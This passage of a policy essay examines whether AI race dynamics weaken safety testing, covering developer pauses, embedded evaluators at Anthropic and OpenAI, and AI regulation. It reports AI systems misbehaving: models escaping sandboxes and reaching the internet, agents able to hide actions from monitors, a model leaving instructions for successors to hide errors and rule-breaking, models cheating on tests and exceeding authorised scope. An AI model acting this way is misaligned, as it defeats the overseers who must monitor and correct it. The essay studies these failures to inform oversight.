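Role-play captures some of what the experiment leaves out. In Intelligence Rising, a board game about the future of AI, teams play governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that there are usually four teams and that a game takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, said attempts to make it much shorter had failed. He and his colleagues also find games played in person more instructive than the online version.

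*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. Races between teams repeatedly made the simulated world less stable. Teams often reached international agreements but had trouble maintaining them. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Unlike the 338 volunteers, these players could bargain with rivals and break agreements.

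These patterns are useful as hypotheses. For example, if agreements in the games tend to fail because teams cannot check on each other, better monitoring should make agreements last longer. But the games do not test that idea, because nobody assigned some groups to play with inspectors and others without. The designers also built a race into the rules, so players could be expected to race. And the account comes from people who ran the games, who may remember dramatic collapses better than uneventful successes.

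Planners can still use role-play to find gaps in a policy before a real event exposes them. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (June 2026) had speakers from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and the group Technology Strategy Roleplay present a game for trying out the next five years of AI in science. If a team discovers in an afternoon that nobody has the authority to act on a warning, that is useful to know, even if the game doesn't measure how often this would happen.

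### An experiment on monitoring itself

Fernández Domingos and Han list monitoring among the changes that future experiments should try. Their game would need only modest alterations. Researchers could assign pairs at random, during the same weeks, to four versions:

| Version | Prize | What a player learns about the rival | Consequence of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No race | always split equally | nothing until the end | none |
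| Unwatched race | to the leader | nothing until the end | none |
| Monitoring | to the leader | each unsafe move, with a 50% chance | none |
| Oversight | to the leader | each unsafe move, with a 50% chance | loss of that round's progress |

In all four versions, a setback would make both players lose their earnings and cancel a donation to charity, representing harm to the public. If people played unsafely more often in the unwatched race than in the version without a race, that would be direct evidence that competition reduces care. If monitoring alone then increased unsafe play, evaluators would have reason to report lapses to a regulator and withhold them from rivals. The last version would show the added effect of the power to act. Under its penalty, unsafe play advances an average of 0.75 steps a round, which is slower than safe play, so an unsafe player risks losing the prize as well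 as income.

The sample would have to be larger than Fernández Domingos and Han's. Judging by how much their participants varied, about 90 pairs in each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of ten percentage points in unsafe play. Four versions would need 720 people, roughly twice as many as they analysed. Paying participants at the same rates would cost at most about £5,000 before donations and fees. Detecting a difference of five points would take four times as many people.

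A second round could test the claim about small probabilities. Half the pairs would face a 30% chance of cancelling a £2 donation, and the other half a 1% chance of cancelling a £60 one. The expected loss is 60 pence in both cases, so if the second group took less care, it would be neglecting the danger because it was rare. Researchers could then repeat the game with staff from frontier developers, whose habits matter more than those of online volunteers, although the sums at stake would still be small.

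## What developers have done under competition

Volunteers playing for £2 are a poor guide to how companies behave, but we can also look at what frontier developers have done. There is some evidence that they give testers less time as competition grows, and one clear case of a developer backing out of a promise that would have slowed it down. Both are what we would expect if racing reduces checking. We would also expect developers to keep going for as long as their rivals do, but there are several cases of developers stopping while their rivals continued.

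### Time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Its sources said the tests had become less thorough and that staff had less time to reduce the risks they found. Testers sometimes had less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

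Former employees also complained that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, and then released a later version. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at the company, questioned whether it was keeping a promise to test customised versions of its models, which can reveal abilities that the standard version does not show. If it wasn't, "the public deserves to know", he said, according to Outsource Accelerator. The Decoder points out that OpenAI's safety report on its o3-mini model gave a result from such a test only for the older GPT-4o.

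OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. If a computer now does a team's week of work in a day, a shorter testing period need not mean less testing. But some dangers take a long time to find, and Windows Central reported that testers discovered some of those in GPT-4 only after two months.

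The eight witnesses described what they had seen at one company, and nobody counted testing days across its releases. OpenAI states in its system card for the o1 models, a safety report issued with a release, that outside red teamers (people who attack a model to find its flaws) had access from early August to mid-September 2024, or about six weeks. A second period, for the full o1 model, began that October. Six weeks falls between the six months of 2023 and the days of 2025, but the three figures do not show a trend, because the red teamers of 2024 tested a series of unfinished versions and may have had only days with the last one.

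The number of releases matters too. A company that goes from one release a year with six months of testing to ten releases a year with a week of testing each cuts its testing per release by 96%, but its total testing per year by only about 60%. Whether the new schedule is more dangerous depends on how much each release differs from the one before.

Some testers made similar complaints in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). They say they get far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit, so they cannot run large tests in the time they have. Axios does not name the testers or the developers they work with, or give the number of days or releases. OpenAI's testers already had only days in 2025, so the drop from weeks to days must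 involve other developers or other testers, unless OpenAI gave its testers more time in between.

Axios's named sources describe related problems. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested. He attributes the short testing windows and limited access to the voluntary nature of the arrangement, because evaluators have to "stay on their good side" for developers to let them in. Testers have an interest in asking for more time and access, and developers in calling the present arrangements adequate. The two reports make it likely that some testing windows have shrunk, but they don't show how much windows have shrunk across the industry, or why.

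### A promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards. The company committed to pausing development and release if a model was about to reach a level before that level's safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

Anthropic (2026) said it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that no company could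 implement some of the strictest safeguards alone. For example, researchers at RAND had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic also cited competition as a reason for dropping a safety commitment. According to Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, it argued that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is the most direct evidence that competition weakens safety commitments, because it comes from a frontier developer explaining its own decision. But companies can choose the reasons they give, and Anthropic's make the change look prudent.

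The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces an escape clause through the pledge's earlier versions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, dated October 2024, it could loosen them if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Competition had therefore made the pledge conditional sixteen months before Anthropic dropped it. Until 2026 Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals had no equivalent. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

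One change bears directly on runaway AI. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy sets a single, higher threshold, which a model reaches when it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make a strong safety argument at that point, but does not commit to making one itself.

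Williams and Freund were mostly worried at first. They thought that without the pledge, Anthropic would be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking a public promise would have damaged its reputation. They also thought a pause would have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously. They feared that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and thought Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation if it believed the problem was collective.

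On reflection, they judged the new policy more favourably. A company that must pause when it declares a threshold crossed has a reason not to declare it, and they had doubted that Anthropic would pause. The new policy did not lower any existing safeguard. Anthropic promised to try to match a rival's more effective safeguards at comparable cost, and to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk, including the risk from some models it uses only internally. Their remaining complaint was that Anthropic would write most of these reports without outside review.

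In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Boston 25 News reported that by November 2026 METR had said the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated how much the company's development had accelerated. METR had seen a private version of the report and other internal data. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended withholding details of the acceleration, saying they were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Competition limited what outsiders could check in this case, although the risk of helping others go faster is also a safety reason to withhold the details.

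Developers can change their policies for reasons unrelated to rivals. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025. The company may have done so to save effort in a race, or because it had come to think the danger was smaller.

### Developers that slowed down

From July 2026 onwards, developers held back some of their own work without waiting for rivals to agree. The table lists the main cases.

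| What the developer held back | Length | Trigger | Before or after harm | Did rivals slow too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: part of the training of its latest models | two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | attack on Hugging Face, and signs that its next model, Astra, was very good at hacking | after | Anthropic, partly |
| OpenAI: release of Astra | several weeks | Astra's hacking ability | before any known harm by Astra | Anthropic, partly |
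| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | a research model reached the internet | after an escape that OpenAI says it contained | no known pause |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | from October, with no end date by 18 November | internal tests of whether it kept to its permissions | before release | no known pause |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | several weeks | followed break-ins during its own tests | after | OpenAI, partly |
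| Meta: release of a Muse model | unknown | safety and security concerns | before release | unclear |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for the models it next intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI used the time to isolate its test environments better and to monitor more of its training.

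OpenAI's new monitoring also takes up computing power for as long as it runs. The company estimates the amount at about 20% of what the monitored models use. A rival with the same hardware that skipped the monitoring could do about a fifth more of the work those models do. In the theoretical models of races, developers avoid this kind of overhead to get ahead. OpenAI took it on even though no rule required its competitors to do the same.

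The delay to Astra is stronger evidence against the claim about racing, because OpenAI acted on a test result rather than on damage Astra had done. By 7 August, OpenAI had found signs that Astra might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. OpenAI confirmed the finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and said its safeguards were now good enough for release, with the most advanced hacking functions limited at first to a group of testers. The delay's length is hard to measure because OpenAI had not announced a release date.

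OpenAI's second training pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error in September to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of its own agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws they could use to leave their sandboxes (sealed test environments) and reach the live internet. After repairs, training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Outsiders could not fully confirm that the wider safeguards were sound. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected safeguards in its released products, but by 22 October neither organisation had verified the repairs,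 as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer stopping a launch because of test results. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited it as an example of holding a model back to meet safety standards, and said the company's new requirements were slowing releases. OpenAI already had Astra to sell, so waiting cost it less than it would have cost a company with nothing new to offer.

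Less is public about the other two developers. Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity tests. This came six months after it dropped its pledge to pause, so the pledge was a poor guide to its behaviour. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the delay of a Muse model in September while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat. Meta had also reported that a model escaped a sandbox in internal testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), but it is unclear whether that led to the delay.

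These cases refute the strongest claim about racing, that no developer will slow down unless its rivals do. They are weaker evidence that developers will slow down enough. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, about 7% of a year, and other work continued during at least the first. In early September, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that it had built an AI system able to work as a research intern, meeting a target from the previous autumn on schedule. Using company data from mid-August to late October, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Since that comparison is with the previous year, Anthropic may still have slowed down for a few weeks in August.

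The companies also had selfish reasons to pause. A developer whose agents break into other firms' computers can expect lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation, so pausing may be good business even in a race. Every pause with a known trigger followed an incident or a worrying test result rather than a merely possible danger. A company might behave differently when a catastrophe is improbable and others would bear most of the loss.

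### Competition, cost and outdated tests

Where checking has become shorter or weaker, the cause may be the expense of computing power and good tests rather than competition. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test built on unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. A developer without rivals would pay the same prices, though it would lose less by using its computers for tests instead of for its next model.

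Tests also go out of date. If every model scores 95% on a test, it no longer distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones, and running it for another month adds little. Anthropic's experience with its laboratory trial suggests that some studies are now too slow for the models they examine. Faster development makes this worse. Competition speeds up development, but so does developers' use of AI, so a sole developer with the same tools could also develop models faster than its tests can keep up.

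A developer may shorten the testing period before release while increasing its testing overall. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes companies testing throughout development instead of relying on a final check before launch. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, a developer becomes safer by moving a month of testing from the end of development to the middle, even though its outside testers would correctly report that they had less time.

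Every frontier developer has rivals, so there is no comparison group. Comparing 2026 with 2023 does not help much, because competition, computing costs, model abilities and release frequency all changed together.

Better records could distinguish between the possible causes. For each release over several years, developers would need to log when testers received each version, how many hours and how much computing power they used, which tests they ran, and when they found each serious problem. If automation explains the shorter testing windows, the number of tests run and problems found should hold steady as testing time falls. If computing costs are the cause, the most expensive tests should disappear first, whatever rivals are doing. If the tests are outdated, they should catch a shrinking share of the problems that later appear in use, even though testing effort holds steady.

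The best evidence that competition shortens testing would be developers changing their plans after a rival unexpectedly launches a similar model. For example, a developer that had scheduled 30 days of testing might cut it to 20. If developers regularly make such cuts after surprise launches but not otherwise, competition is the likely reason, because computing costs and the quality of tests would not have changed overnight. If testing periods typically vary by about 15 days, detecting an average cut of 10 days would take about 35 releases after a surprise launch and 35 without one. At 50 releases a year across the industry, half of them after a surprise launch, collecting that many would take nearly a year and a half.

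*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) suggests a rule that would create part of this record. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a powerful model with an auditor. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. The auditor would have a dated entry for every version, including those the public never sees. The auditor would also need the hours and results of the testing, because a waiting period would not prove that anyone was testing. If almost every developer put its models to work on the first permitted day, while outside testers were still asking for more time, that would be a sign that the minimum was making companies wait longer than they would have chosen to.

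## Monitoring as it has been tried

An auditor who only logs each new version of a model learns little about how the model behaves or how its developer handles warnings. In autumn 2026, evaluators negotiated with frontier developers for much more access. The resulting arrangements differ in what evaluators monitor and at what stage, who chooses the evaluators, what they may publish, and what happens if they find a problem.

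### Tests just before release

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. In June, METR (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way. OpenAI provided the model's unedited written reasoning and a version of the model without the usual guardrails, which is much more than a customer gets. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. Readers of such a report cannot know whether the evaluators found something worse that they were unable to publish.

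Evaluators were also short of time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra in five business days and got four. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Evaluators who find a fault may be unable to check the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AISI could not properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, so the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked.

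Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that giving external evaluators more time with the finished model would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. A model still in internal use could also sabotage its successor. And much of the risk depends on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use, which nobody can learn by questioning the model.

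### METR at Anthropic

On 12 September Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match him. Six days later Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says that a METR team had since started to receive employee-like access.

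Under the terms reported in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can dispute a redaction in public without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

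METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators. SecureBio, in the lowest, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

The terms could have been more restrictive. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, because they feared exposing trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The right to publish matters. In November, METR said that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much the company's development had accelerated. Under terms like those METR accepted from OpenAI in June, a developer could have blocked that statement.

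Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. The access is similar, but banks don't choose their inspectors, and METR has no regulatory power, so Anthropic decides what to do about its findings. In the threshold rule, such an evaluator should raise q, the chance that somebody sees the danger. It raises a, the chance that somebody acts in time, only as far as embarrassment or a persuasive argument moves the company.

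### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* appeared on 16 November and named four evaluators, METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, each with a separate task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and unfinished models.

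METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) A second METR assessment, of the monitors themselves, still depended on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

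Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check for deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site from early December, with access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may publish results only on released models, so the public will hear nothing about that one. But it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release, so a bad finding would at least go directly to people who can act on it, rather than through the staff responsible for the problem.

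Goodfire studies what happens inside models. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour. They will do this mainly for OpenAI's staff, but will also publish some of what they learn. thezvi thinks this looks like contract work. The work may make the models safer, but a team that helps repair a system is poorly placed to judge it.

### Apollo's terms

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most detailed of the four agreements, under which a team of six is working inside OpenAI for four months. The team is looking for subversion, which means a model undermining the methods its developer uses to align or control it or its successors. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had already reported something close to this in GPT-5.6 Sol, which began during training to leave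 instructions advising later versions to hide errors and rule-breaking from users.

The team is to test four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests and deliberate attacks on the model do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, somebody could detect it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, since finding no attempts is reassuring only if an attempt would be detectable. Suppose a model attempts subversion in one internal task in 100,000. To have a 95% chance of including at least one attempt, Apollo would have to examine about 300,000 transcripts chosen at random. If only half of all attempts leave a trace, it would need 600,000. Even 300,000 is almost 600 transcripts per person per working day, so the team would have to leave most of the reading to AI tools. The investigators of the Hugging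 Face attack did this too, and Mother Jones quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, saying that the tools' output was often wrong or missing key details.

To test the claims, Apollo can see relevant code and data, training records that include the model's reasoning and rewards, and flagged behaviour. It can also question unfinished versions of models. The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because sharing it is technically infeasible, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. An evaluator who never sees the material will find it hard to tell why it was withheld.

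Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and the other on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the removals affect its conclusions. A reader might learn that a monitor had failed without learning how Apollo knew, and would have to rely on Apollo's reputation.

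A stricter rule applies to conversations. Apollo cannot publish something an employee said unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this attestation). For example, an engineer might mention that staff switched off a monitor for a week to save computing power. If Apollo can confirm this from the monitor's records, it can publish it. If it can't access the records, it needs OpenAI's confirmation, and if OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps gossip out of a public report, but OpenAI can also use it to keep out an accurate warning if the only proof is in a restricted file.

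OpenAI also picks which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If someone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wants to tell Apollo about a problem that management is ignoring would have to do so with management's knowledge.

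By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about what they had signed. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports a complaint from Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, that OpenAI was limiting the work to "one part of one model's training". If he is right, Apollo could partly test the claim about training but could say little about internal use. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation. The reports due at the end of the pilot should show who was right, because Apollo kept the right to describe the pilot's limits.

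### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's staff messages on Slack. This is a serious gap for anyone studying the July attack, because those messages are an obvious place to look for how OpenAI mishandled the early warnings. thezvi adds that none of the four agreements covers checking whether a company keeps its own safety commitments, which was the main job Amodei had in mind.

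OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. One reasonable argument for starting small is that an evaluator whose laptop can access everything is a target for thieves. But Altman promised more than a small start, and METR had received more access from Anthropic a month earlier.

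OpenAI made critics more suspicious in October when it dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, OpenAI's stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. The researchers say they fear that OpenAI is retreating from its pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week he saw auditors bargaining for small improvements in access, and that no colleague could explain why this was necessary after Altman's promise. Another, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators and now calls the pledge an "awkward overpromise".

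The public record does not settle whether the dismissals were fair. A company has to be able to punish real leaks, and former employees have reason to think the worst of a company that dismissed them. Either way, the dismissals are likely to hurt monitoring, because the remaining staff now know they can be disciplined for talking to outsiders about safety.

### Who pays the evaluators

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only its computing costs, equipment and workspace. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies either, but it uses their models without paying the full computing cost and works on models that are not public. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that both arrangements give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some of its own people have close personal relationships with people who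 work at AI companies.

Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest. Another part of the firm promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, so a damning evaluation would hurt its sales. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators. Goodfire would have had an even closer tie to an AI developer if OpenAI had bought it. The Information reported that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for the company, and that Goodfire declined.

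Developers can influence evaluators through access as well as payment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", because an evaluator that refuses their terms gets no access. The field has a few dozen organisations, and most people with the right skills have worked with or for a developer. Banning every such tie would leave few evaluators. It would help more to stop developers from choosing their evaluators. For example, developers could pay a fee into a fund, and a public body could use it to pay the evaluators it assigns. An evaluator could then publish an unfavourable report without risking future work.

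### The White House Accord

Politicians could have imposed such a system in September but chose to accept a promise from companies. On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. The companies also promised internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press.

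The Accord has no legal force. NDTV Profit reported that President Trump called it "morally binding". A signatory that picks a friendly auditor, gives it only a week and ignores its findings would not be fined, though it would face public criticism and perhaps the president's displeasure. OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of its commitments under the Accord. That is plausible, because the Accord's promise to use an independent evaluator is much weaker than Altman's promise of employee-like access. The Accord also lets each company choose how fast it develops AI, and Gan's model suggests that audits alone do not slow a race.

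### European and American law

The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, ask for access to source code, and evaluate a model directly or through experts it appoints. If it finds a serious risk, it can require changes or order the developer to withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

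These powers let the Commission act on a bad finding, which no embedded evaluator can do, but they may not apply before a model is released. A developer must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the computing threshold, possibly during training. However, most of the Act applies only to models on the European market, and a model that a company uses only for its own research may not be covered. The Act also doesn't require developers to hire outside evaluators, although it recommends doing so, according to NPR.

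California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, covers internal use more directly. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and, normally every three months, send the state's emergency office a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The Act also protects employees who report serious dangers.

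But its definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures somebody, and deception by a model counts if it happens outside a test and raises the risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and might not have qualified. Developers also write the risk summaries themselves. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with yearly revenue of $50 billion earns that in about ten minutes, and three per cent of its revenue is $1.5 billion.

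New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in April 2026. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. A shorter deadline helps only once a developer knows what has happened. OpenAI took nine days to connect the Hugging Face break-in with its own agents. Even if both laws had covered the break-in, a report filed at the deadline would have arrived 12 days after it under a 72-hour rule and 24 days after it under a 15-day rule.

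Two bills in Congress would cover internal use nationwide. Fist, Khan and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. It would require developers to explain publicly how they assess risk before using a model internally, send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from that use, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports on internal models that can speed up or automate AI research unprompted, which is the ability a runaway would start from.

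In the meantime, states can use the courts. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can punish a developer and force it to hand over documents, but only after something has gone wrong.

The table compares six of the arrangements.

| Arrangement | What outsiders watch | Stage | Who picks the evaluator | What they can publish | After a bad finding |
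|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | one model's abilities | before release | OpenAI | what OpenAI approves | OpenAI decides |
| METR at Anthropic | models, incidents and practices | throughout development | Anthropic | its findings, with narrow redactions | Anthropic decides |
| Apollo at OpenAI | signs of subversion | disputed | OpenAI | its conclusions, but not always the evidence | OpenAI decides |
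| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests | late training and internal models | OpenAI | results on released models only | full report to a board committee |
| EU AI Act | models with systemic risk | mainly from release | the Commission | limited by confidentiality rules | changes, withdrawal or fines |
| California's act | developers' own reports | release and internal use | nobody; the state reads the reports | developers publish their frameworks | fines up to $1 million |

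The evaluators who see the most have no power to act, while the most powerful authority is the least certain to see how developers use their models internally. A law could combine this access and power by requiring developers to admit evaluators like METR and to send the evaluators' unredacted findings to a regulator that can order changes. thezvi, in *AI #197*, reports that Amodei has since set out five things he wants in AI legislation, along with steps Anthropic has taken alone. According to EconoTimes, one of these steps is a 14-day wait before anyone can use a newly trained frontier model for research.

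### Between countries

No regulator can order a foreign rival to open its records. Axios and Reuters reported that after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The two countries planned a further exchange by November. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if one country's AI agents broke into the other's systems. But each government learns only what the other chooses to tell it, which is too little to support an agreement that either would gain by breaking.

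Computer chips may offer a way to monitor AI development. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, so the chips are easier to count than researchers or ideas. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, proposes a system with three parts. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model being trained. Developers would keep enough records to prove how they produced the model in the snapshot. Governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could assemble a secret stock.

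Inspectors would need to examine only a small sample of chips. If a forbidden training run used 1% of a country's declared chips, and each of those chips held a snapshot that revealed the run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), even if the country had millions of chips. The calculation fails if the run used undeclared chips, or if engineers learned to erase or forge the snapshots, so tracking the supply of chips and protecting their software matter more than the number of inspections.

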